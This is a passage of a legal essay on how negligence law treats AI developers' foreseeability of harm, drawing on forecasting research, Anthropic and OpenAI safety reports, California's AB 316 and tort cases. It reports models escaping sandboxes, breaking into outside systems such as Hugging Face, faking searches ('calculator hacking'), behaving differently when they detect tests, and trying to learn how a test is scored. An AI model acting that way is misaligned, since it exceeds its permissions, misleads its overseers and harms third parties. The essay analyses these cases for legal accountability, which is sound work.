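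Developers can partly get around this problem by forecasting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, dropped the assumption that every conversation is equally risky. Some queries are far more likely than others to draw a bad answer, and much of the danger comes from the worst few. The researchers estimated the probability of a bad answer for each query in a small test set and examined the ten highest probabilities. They found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. When this probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks toward zero by about the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries.

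For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10³ chance of drawing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10² chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 0.9 at 100,000 queries. The worst of those should then draw a bad answer about 13% of the time, although nobody has yet tried that many.

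Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. One of the answers they tracked was a sentence naming two household products that give off chlorine gas when mixed. The neighbor's lawyer would want the jury to hear this, because it means researchers at a leading developer were using almost the same failure as an example in early 2025.

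The researchers acknowledge that the method has limits. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one fixed sentence or keyword rather than of useful instructions in general. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, still far fewer than a public chatbot receives. They also assumed that the public would ask the same sorts of things as the testers.

OpenAI has tested how well it can forecast a model's misbehavior before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, removed identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 categories of misbehavior in those replies, and later in real conversations after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Forecast and actual rates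 were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate rose or fell by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time.

The worst forecast was for GPT-5.4. The researchers predicted that 1.7 in every 100,000 replies would involve "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the test set-up and the live service, which better engineering could reduce. Overall, the new method did no better than assuming that each model would misbehave as often as the one before it. This result is more awkward for defendants, because a company that has merely counted its last model's failures already has a fair forecast for the next one.

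### Published rates as evidence

A developer that publishes a failure rate also creates evidence of what it knew. In its September 2026 safety report on a model called Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that some unwanted actions, all aimed at finishing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (the model's individual outputs). At a rate of 0.01%, 100 million completions would include 10,000 such actions. The same report describes an outside tester seeing the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

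Suppose an agent running on Mythos 5.1 escapes its sandbox and deletes a clinic's records, and a patient is hurt as a result. If this happened after the report came out, Anthropic could hardly argue that an escape was unforeseeable. If an earlier model had done the same in July, the report would be weaker evidence, because courts ask what a defendant knew or should have known when it acted. The patient would need test results from before July, which the patient might get through discovery.

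An improved test result can help either side in a negligence suit. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). In a suit over that model, the injured person could cite the tests to show that Anthropic knew about the danger, and Anthropic could cite them to show that it had worked on the problem. Neither could treat the test results as the rate of escapes in ordinary use.

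### New kinds of misbehavior

Misbehavior of a kind nobody has seen before is much harder to forecast. In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The training data included nothing about violence or power, yet the model began to answer unrelated questions with talk of killing humans and taking over the world. Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results highly surprising.

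Later experiments have made the effect less mysterious. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models with public weights. Only two showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. It tended to appear late in training, after the model had largely learned the task. In five of the seven cases where it occurred, stopping early avoided it entirely and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is an avoidable by-product of training rather than an unforeseen risk. They also point out that Betley's team picked its eight main questions because the answers were interesting. Those questions drew misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

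Keeping harmful examples out of the training data does not fully prevent misalignment. In *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, researchers trained models on harmless but unusual preferences, artistic in one data set and scatological in another. They classed 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. The rates were much higher in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), where models trained on narrow sets of bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on other subjects.

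Developers may be able to predict even this, though the evidence is early. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow training and used it to partly predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards.

A company that sold a specialized coding model in 2024 and later learned that the model had urged a customer to attack someone could fairly say that experts would not have expected this. But, as with the burning rat, only the cause was surprising, not the type of injury. The company has a better argument that it did not breach its duty of care, since in 2024 nobody had a reason to test a coding model for talk of violence. A company that trains a model the same way now should know to test it on unrelated subjects or to stop the training earlier.

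An audit can also catch a new kind of misbehavior before the public does. Calculator hacking was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their simulation for that release and found that an automated review of the replies would have exposed the behavior beforehand. This is one success with a fairly common behavior, and they call the evidence limited.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

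A rate measured in a test is a poor predictor of the rate in real use if the model behaves differently when tested, and models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had a separate run of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

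A model may recognize a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

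Developers know about this weakness in their evidence. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than it believes, that a model's tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. An injured person's lawyer would present these statements as proof that Anthropic knew its tests could miss something. Anthropic's lawyers would reply that a careful company discloses such limitations, and would ask what else it should have done.

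A developer might test its model on realistic material. When Williams and colleagues started from real conversations, all three of their measures of test awareness came within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in actual use. A developer might also search the records of what the model has already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four occasions on which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security tests in which the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet.

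Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August 2026 the company discovered that it had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic therefore had a record of the January incident for about seven months without knowing about it. If the same behavior had injured someone in June, the parties would dispute how soon a reasonable developer would have searched its files. Developers have had less excuse for not searching since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

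### The knowledge of an expert

American courts worked out how much a manufacturer must learn about its own product largely in lawsuits over asbestos. Clarence Borel developed asbestosis after installing insulation for more than thirty years, and he died of a cancer linked to asbestos before trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law upheld a verdict against the manufacturers. It held them to "the knowledge and skill of an expert." A manufacturer must therefore keep up with scientific discoveries, and the law presumes that it knows what it would have learned by doing so. It must also test its product, with an effort "commensurate with the dangers involved." The evidence indicated that none of the manufacturers had ever tested their products' effects on the workers who used them.

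Borel's family won on strict liability, but the court treated the expert standard as relevant to negligence as well. It is uncertain whether judges will expressly apply this standard for manufacturers to AI companies, since they have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. The result in a negligence case may not differ much, because under Section 12 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts the jury already considers a defendant's superior skill and knowledge when judging its care.

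The expert standard does not make manufacturers responsible for dangers that no expert could have discovered. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard sued manufacturers of asbestos products for failing to warn him. The California Supreme Court held that even under strict liability the manufacturers could defend themselves by showing that the risk was neither known nor knowable in light of the "best scientific and medical knowledge available" when they made and sold the products.

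The court also explained that negligence differs because the jury asks what a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known and warned about. Such a manufacturer might know of a risk and sensibly decide that it did not call for a warning.

New Jersey's highest court had taken the opposite view in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), refusing to let asbestos makers argue that the danger was undiscoverable when they sold the product. It reasoned that the makers were better able than the victims to spread the cost, that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier, and that the state of knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had discolored a child's teeth, the same court confined *Beshada* to its circumstances but required the manufacturer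 to prove that the information had not been reasonably available. It also said that complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers would be enough to require a warning.

*Beshada* was a strict liability decision, and few courts would follow it in a negligence case, where a defendant's reasonable ignorance matters. Its point about research still applies to AI. If every developer ran the same few cheap tests, their shared ignorance would prove little about what a careful company could have learned. The neighbor could make much the same argument under *Borel*, based on the duty to test.

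The harder question is how quickly published research becomes part of what a developer must do. Under the expert standard, a court would treat a developer in late 2025 as having read Jones and colleagues, but the developer might not have had to use their method, because Choi's exception for cutting-edge research might apply. That exception becomes harder to invoke as more developers use such methods. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had run its own forecasts on four releases, so a large competitor would have trouble describing forecasting as experimental. A three-person company that fine-tunes someone else's model could more plausibly say that it lacked the data, but *Borel* ties the amount of testing to the danger of the product, not the size of the firm.

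### Who is able to find out

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) that ordinary users should not be responsible for foreseeing what an AI system does. People expect others to behave sensibly because they share biology, culture and experience. They extend the same trust to a chatbot because it writes fluently, although its fluency reveals little about how it will behave. The companies that make closed systems, meaning those whose code is not public, have the computers, time and expertise to investigate. The paradox is that these companies could foresee the harm but currently have the least incentive to look for it.

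Rane's example of an image classifier shows why access matters. The system identified photographs of wolves well, but researchers discovered that it was relying on the snow in the background. A user who saw only correct answers would have had no reason to doubt it. Someone with the training photographs could have noticed that most of the wolves stood in snow and tested the system on a photograph of a wolf on grass.

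Rane concludes from this that the makers of closed systems have a duty to investigate their models thoroughly, record their efforts to correct harmful tendencies, and explain the results in terms outsiders can understand. Rane also proposes that courts presume that AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior, and that AI is unsuited to decisions that could seriously hurt people. A company could rebut these presumptions, for example with evidence that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its actual uses. Rane compares the problem to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from some accidents when the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury.

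The argument about who should do the testing is persuasive, and it fits the expert standard in *Borel*. The duty of disclosure goes further than current negligence law. Courts require warnings about particular dangers, but a company is not ordinarily liable to an injured person merely for keeping its test results secret. Rane's contrast is also too sharp in places, because outsiders can learn something about a closed model. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private records with WildChat, a public collection of chats, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using the private records. Some users also know a good deal, especially businesses that build a model into their own services and can test it there.

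### What reasonable testing would miss

Even a conscientious developer will miss some problems. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. A developer also learns little about a tool it adds this year by testing on last year's conversations. And if a model behaves well only when the situation looks like a test, ordinary testing may make the developer overconfident.

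None of this automatically excuses a developer, because testing is only one precaution. Suppose the neighbor's company expects 10 million conversations a year on household cleaning, and one in a million, or ten a year, includes a recipe for poisonous gas. If one recipe in 50 leads to a serious poisoning, and each poisoning costs $5 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year (10 × 1/50 × $5 million). Under the *Carroll Towing* formula, a $200,000-a-year filter that checks every answer for dangerous mixtures would be worth having, even if the company had never seen the chatbot give such a recipe. The company needs to know only that chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice about chemicals, which any expert knows.

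A company is not liable in negligence for harm that no reasonable test would have revealed and no reasonable safeguard would have stopped, because it was not careless. The voice assistant that caused an unknown disorder of balance is one example. Another might be a failure that arose only from a combination of tools nobody had thought to connect, if a general limit on the agent's actions would not have prevented it.

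The neighbor must normally prove that the company's failure was not of this kind. Ramakrishnan would let an injured person go before a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people may legitimately expect.

If the company has kept the version of the model that gave the recipe, an expert can also settle the matter by running the tests it skipped and counting the dangerous answers, an option the asbestos workers did not have. The expert would have to use questions that a reasonable developer would have thought of at the time, phrased as ordinary customers phrase them. Repeating the man's question until the recipe came out would prove that the model could give it, which nobody disputes, but not that a careful company would have found out.

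## Can a developer say that the AI acted on its own?

A company that should have found the danger by testing can still argue that the chatbot worked out the recipe by itself. A court that accepted this autonomy defense would excuse the company despite its carelessness. It would treat the chatbot's answer as a superseding cause, as courts have sometimes treated a stranger's crime.

### A machine that learns after its sale

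A developer's claim that the AI acted on its own is most plausible when the system keeps learning after it is sold. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, explains this argument before rejecting it. The argument is that training such a system is more like coaching than programming, because the system tries things and does more of what succeeds. After the sale, it learns from its owner and surroundings, and the developer loses control over what it learns. Any bad behavior, on this view, then has causes outside the developer's work. Kowert quotes Matthew Scherer, who suggested in 2016 that such systems might deal with people so unpredictably that courts could view them as a superseding cause of the harm.

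In one of Kowert's examples, a racist buys a robot butler that learns from its owner. When a Black delivery driver comes to the door, the robot mistakes the driver for a burglar and attacks. The developer could say that it sold a harmless machine, and that no test before the sale could have revealed a tendency that did not yet exist. This argument is hard to answer because the forecasting methods that OpenAI and others have tried measure a finished model, not how it may change after a year of learning from a racist owner.

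Current chatbots mostly do not learn this way. The company normally fixes the weights before release, and a user's remarks affect later answers only because the software feeds earlier messages or saved notes back into the model. The neighbor's company could have tested the same model that the man with the bucket used. The argument is stronger for a developer that publishes its weights, if a customer trains the model further and the altered version hurts someone.

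Kowert does not expect the argument to work even for the butler, because most courts now ask only whether the intervening event was foreseeable in a general way. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, where boiling-hot liquid burned a worker. New York's highest court let a jury decide whether the contractor should have protected the site better, because the contractor could be liable without foreseeing exactly how the accident would happen. Similarly, a developer that sells a machine designed to learn from its owner can expect some owners to teach it badly. Kowert thinks juries will usually divide the blame between developer and owner under comparative fault.

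### Tigers, employees and airlines

A common reply to the autonomy defense is that an AI system is not a legal person. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego made this point in its *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to California's governor. An AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so an injured person who could blame only the AI would recover nothing. This is a good reason to reject the defense, but it does not show that the defense misstates the law, because a superseding cause need not be a person. Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts covers "a force of nature or an independent act," so a storm can qualify even though nobody can collect damages from it.

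A better reply is that the AI's behavior is not independent of the developer. Judge Richard Posner, in a 2001 opinion that Kowert quotes, observed that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot avoid liability by calling the tiger the superseding cause of the mauling. The tiger chooses its victim and the zoo cannot predict the choice, but the zoo keeps the tiger in a cage because it might attack someone. A developer has less excuse than the zoo because the developer designed the AI.

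Treating the AI as a person could also backfire on the company. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employers were careful. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) raises the question of whether owners of a "rogue" AI would claim that it had acted outside its duties, as employers do when an employee strays far from the job. A company that persuaded a court to see its chatbot as a decision-maker might be liable, as its employer, for harm it caused, without any proof that the company was careless.

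The best-known attempt to separate a company from its chatbot comes from Canada. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), another California bill analysis, recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares for his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Passengers actually had to apply before the flight, so the airline refused to pay. It argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

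News reports have attributed to Air Canada the claim that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity." In the passage that the Assembly committee quotes, those are the words of the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, describing what the airline's position amounted to. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt had claimed negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision binds no American court, and the sum was tiny. It also did not test whether the defense could work when an AI does something surprising, since a chatbot could be expected to misstate its owner's refund policy.

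### Is unpredictability a design choice?

Many legal scholars assume that AI systems are by nature hard to understand and act without supervision. Abungu argues that both features result from "abstraction choices." In computer science, to abstract is to describe a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how they relate. An engineer who describes a coffee machine as taking in water and beans and producing coffee has chosen to leave out where the beans come from. Abungu takes the example and the underlying idea from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and two co-authors.

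Applied to AI, the argument is that developers choose unpredictability for commercial reasons and so should not be able to use it as an excuse. They could build decision trees, sets of written rules or small neural networks, whose workings people can follow. They build very large networks instead because these perform better, and they let training find whatever patterns raise the score. They also choose to let systems act without supervision. A developer who uses reinforcement learning specifies a reward and leaves the system to find ways of earning it, accepting that nobody can predict how it will handle every situation. Abungu concludes that courts should relax the foreseeability requirement for people injured by autonomous agents.

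Abungu answers three objections. The first is that such complex systems are inherently unpredictable, whatever anyone intended. He replies that building them is still abstraction, even though they are very complex, and that developers could make them less unpredictable by choosing more thoughtfully. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside a model. Abungu considers this spending an afterthought, secondary to performance. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way. He replies that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

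The reply about custom is legally sound, but the other two do not show that an equally capable interpretable model was available. Even if developers treat interpretability as secondary, putting it first might not have produced one. Abungu himself acknowledges that developers often reject transparent models because they would be less accurate or harder to scale. The problem is worse for a general chatbot, since nobody has built a decision tree that can converse on any topic a customer raises.

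Whether a usable alternative exists depends on the task. Suppose the neighbor's company sold an app that only answered questions about household cleaning. It could replace the language model with a library of answers checked by a chemist, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 a year in salaries and lost customers. If the expected loss from poisonings is $1 million a year, as in the earlier example, choosing the language model is careless under *Carroll Towing*. Now suppose the cleaning questions go to a general chatbot that is worth $500 million a year to its users and has expected harms of every kind totaling $50 million. Replacing the model with written rules would destroy the product, so B far exceeds P × L and choosing the model was reasonable. Failing to add a $200,000 filter for dangerous mixtures could still be careless.

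If the developer had no usable alternative to the opaque model, Abungu's argument cannot show that choosing it was a fault. The argument can still support making whoever profits from an unpredictable machine pay for its accidents, but that would be strict liability, and Abungu presents his argument as one based on fault.

The argument that unpredictability results from a developer's design choices is much stronger for autonomy than for opacity. Even a developer that cannot build an interpretable model can decide whether an agent may spend money or reach the open internet, and whether a person must approve its riskier actions. Each limit is a real alternative whose burden a jury can weigh, so the developer cannot call the agent's autonomy an outside force. An injured person must still identify a foreseeable type of harm, although a developer that knows its system acts unpredictably has more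 reason to take precautions.

### What California has ruled out

California Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted by AB 316 and in force since January 1, 2026, bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The Assembly privacy committee's staff read this broad definition as covering everything from search engines and social media algorithms to the most advanced models.

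Clause (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." This covers the company that trained a model, a business that fine-tuned it, a hospital that relied on it, and the man with the bucket, who used the chatbot. The clause also applies to claims other than negligence, such as defamation and product liability.

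Under clause (c), a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability," and may offer evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity." The wording is odd because the plaintiff normally has to prove causation and foreseeability, while the defendant has to prove an affirmative defense. The bill's history makes the purpose clear. TechNet, a technology industry group, had complained that the original one-sentence ban would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error and so risk creating strict liability. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude any evidence about the AI.

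The Senate added clause (c) on September 2, 2025. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, told the governor that the change had removed the opposition. The final votes were 38–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The bill took little away from AI companies. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) described it as "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the autonomy defense. The companies had relied on other arguments, such as free speech, the federal law that shields online platforms, and the plaintiff's failure to prove the elements of the claim. The Senate committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defense, and stressed that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case.

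The Assembly staff illustrated AB 316 with a company that makes navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, the company skips recommended safety steps and does not properly test how the software handles construction zones. A car comes to an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and badly injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins by showing that the testing was inadequate, and it makes no difference that the software "decided" to accelerate. The case is easy because navigation software developers should expect road closures. If the company had tested thoroughly and no reasonable test had revealed the failure, the pedestrian would lose on breach, and AB 316 would not help.

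In the same analysis, the staff wrote that defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably," and that the bill aimed to foreclose this argument. The final text does not support that statement, which is older than clause (c). The privacy committee had already quoted it in May 2025 from an earlier analysis of the bill. A lawyer for an injured person may cite it as evidence of what the legislature intended, but a judge should give more weight to clause (c), which expressly preserves evidence of foreseeability.

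In the neighbor's case, the company's possible arguments would probably fare as follows:

| The company's argument | May it argue this in California? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot caused the poisoning, not the company | No |
| No reasonable developer would have expected this type of harm | Yes |
| The company tested as carefully as a reasonable developer would | Yes |
| The man with the bucket deserves most of the blame | Yes |
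| The chatbot's answer was an unforeseeable intervening cause | Unsettled |

The last argument combines what clause (b) forbids with what clause (c) allows. A judge could reasonably let the company present its evidence that the answer was unforeseeable, but tell the jury not to treat the chatbot as an independent actor whose conduct ends the company's liability. The jury would then decide whether this type of harm was foreseeable, as in any negligence case.

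A company might also cite the words "any other person or entity" to ask the jury to assign a share of the fault to the AI itself. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, so any share assigned to the AI would reduce the injured person's compensation. This argument should fail, because an AI is not a legal entity and assigning it fault would bring back the defense that clause (b) removes.

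It is also uncertain whether AB 316 applies to injuries that happened before 2026. The question could arise in San Francisco, where in February 2026 a court coordinated twelve suits over psychological harm from ChatGPT (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). No court appears to have applied AB 316 in a ruling.

### Similar rules elsewhere

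Utah adopted a narrower rule in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement or committed the offending act. The rule does not cover ordinary negligence suits.

The European Union went further in Directive (EU) 2024/2853, its new law imposing strict liability for defective products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, even if the company runs it on its own servers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and judges must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. In the preamble, the lawmakers explain that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that the behavior causes. This is the opposite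 of what Scherer suggested, because the product's ability to behave unexpectedly becomes a reason to hold the manufacturer liable.

Even so, European manufacturers can generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The California Supreme Court's asbestos ruling in *Anderson* gave manufacturers a similar defense, but the European one is harder to use for a chatbot, because a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks still controls it and has to keep up with new discoveries. The directive does not change the rules for negligence claims, which each member state sets for itself. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

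### The attack on Hugging Face

The autonomy defense was mostly theoretical until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to City & State PA (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model in an environment meant to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet and into Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. The evaluation group METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

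California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it. Attorney General Rob Bonta objects that public accounts have evoked science fiction about "rogue" AI. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

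Bonta also writes that the models "do not behave predictably." The two statements are consistent, because OpenAI may have known that agents with strong hacking abilities might attack something outside the test, even if it could not predict which system they would attack or how. Bonta uses the models' unpredictability as a reason why OpenAI needed better containment.

The most important allegation for foreseeability is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. If Bonta can prove this, OpenAI had specific warning of the danger. The allegation that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade is weaker, because a company can expect criminals to misuse AI without expecting its own test to go wrong. Bonta also reports OpenAI's admission that it lost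 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This does little to show what was foreseeable in July unless some of those incidents came earlier and OpenAI knew, or should have known, about them.

Bonta is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than for negligence. California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law deals with serious interference with rights that the whole public shares. The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties and take away profits from the risky practices. It does not need to prove a duty of care to a particular victim or an injury like the neighbor's. A victory would therefore not settle how foreseeability applies in negligence, although documents disclosed in the suit could help people who later sue for negligence.

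AB 316 may not apply to the state's suit either. Clause (b) concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff," which here is the People of California, but the agents broke into a private company's systems. Bonta could answer that the danger to the public harms the People.

OpenAI's public reply did not rely on the autonomy defense. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since the attack the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

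The reply may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it hurts the company on foreseeability. If every major lab has identified the problem of agents that disobey instructions, an expert developer should know about it, and a court following *Borel* would hold OpenAI to that knowledge. But Pusateri was speaking to a reporter in November and did not say when the labs had identified the problem, so OpenAI could maintain that they understood it fully only after July.

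The attack's novelty does not help the developer much either. A harm can be foreseeable before it has happened to anyone, as the burning rat in *United Novelty* shows. The January intrusion that Anthropic found in its own records only in August suggests that a break-in during such a test was not a freak event, though it does not prove what OpenAI should have known in July.

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, foreseeability would probably be the easier part of its case. The main reason to contain agents during a hacking test is that they might hack someone outside it, so the break-in is clearly within the scope of the risk under section 29. Hugging Face would have more trouble showing a compensable injury, because much of the loss from a break-in is purely financial, such as the expense of investigating and repairing it. A hospital patient hurt because an escaped agent shut down medical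 equipment would not have that problem.

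## When does a user's wrongdoing end the developer's liability?

Even if the company cannot blame its chatbot, it can still blame the man with the bucket. He meant to make his neighbor miserable, and the neighbor would be healthy if he had kept the bucket at home. If a court treats his act as a superseding cause, the company owes nothing, however careless its testing was. Robertson's *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* describes the ordinary person's view that the mugger should be held responsible, not a more remote defendant who was merely negligent. Defendants usually add that nobody has a general duty to protect one person from another.

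### How a later crime breaks the chain

Judges once decided these cases by looking for the last wrongdoer. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of a train engineer who carelessly fails to sound the horn at a crossing. A careless motorist then pushes another car onto the tracks, where the train hits it. The railroad escaped liability because the motorist's carelessness came later, even if the horn would have prevented the collision. A deliberate crime excused the first wrongdoer even more readily.

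Courts have since softened the rule. Many still use the version in the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, the predecessor of the one described earlier. Under section 448, a later crime or intentional wrong is a superseding cause even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity for it, unless the defendant realized, or should have realized, that somebody was likely to use the opportunity that way. Under section 449, if the likelihood of the later act is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent," the act does not relieve the defendant of liability, whether it was innocent, careless or criminal.

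The exception makes sense because the risk of someone else's wrongdoing is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A night watchman who leaves a warehouse unlocked is careless because thieves might come in. If a theft excused him, he could never be liable for the thefts his employer hired him to prevent.

New York's highest court reasoned this way in *Derdiarian*, the case of the driver who had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The contractor had put up a single wooden barricade, but an expert testified that contractors usually blocked the whole width of the excavation with a truck, heavy equipment or a pile of dirt. A proper barrier is needed mainly because some driver may come through carelessly, so this driver's failure to take his medicine did not automatically excuse the contractor. The court contrasted an earlier case in which a rental company supplied a car with a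 faulty trunk lid, and another driver carelessly hit the customer when he stopped to fix it. The rental company was not liable, because the other driver's carelessness had nothing to do with the lid.

In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), the same court dealt with a theft. Two fifteen-year-olds with summer jobs at a high school took chemicals from an unlocked laboratory while the adults were on a coffee break. They dropped the chemicals from a window into some bushes, planning to collect them after work. An eight-year-old found them, mistook them for sand and played with them and some matches. The chemicals exploded and burned his hands, arms and face.

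The school argued that the theft was a superseding cause. The court agreed that a deliberate or criminal act generally ends the first wrongdoer's liability, and the New York Appellate Division (2018) has since repeated the rule. But the rule does not apply when the act is the foreseeable harm that the defendant had a duty to guard against, such as children taking chemicals that a school should have locked up.

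The school's own safety regulations, which required locked storage, helped show that it knew the danger. A developer's terms of use could have the same effect. If the company forbids customers to ask for poison recipes and trains the chatbot to refuse such requests, these measures show that it expected some customers to ask.

The Restatement (Third) drops the term "superseding cause" but, according to Open Casebook, reaches much the same results. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Section 34 applies the same scope-of-the-risk test as section 29.

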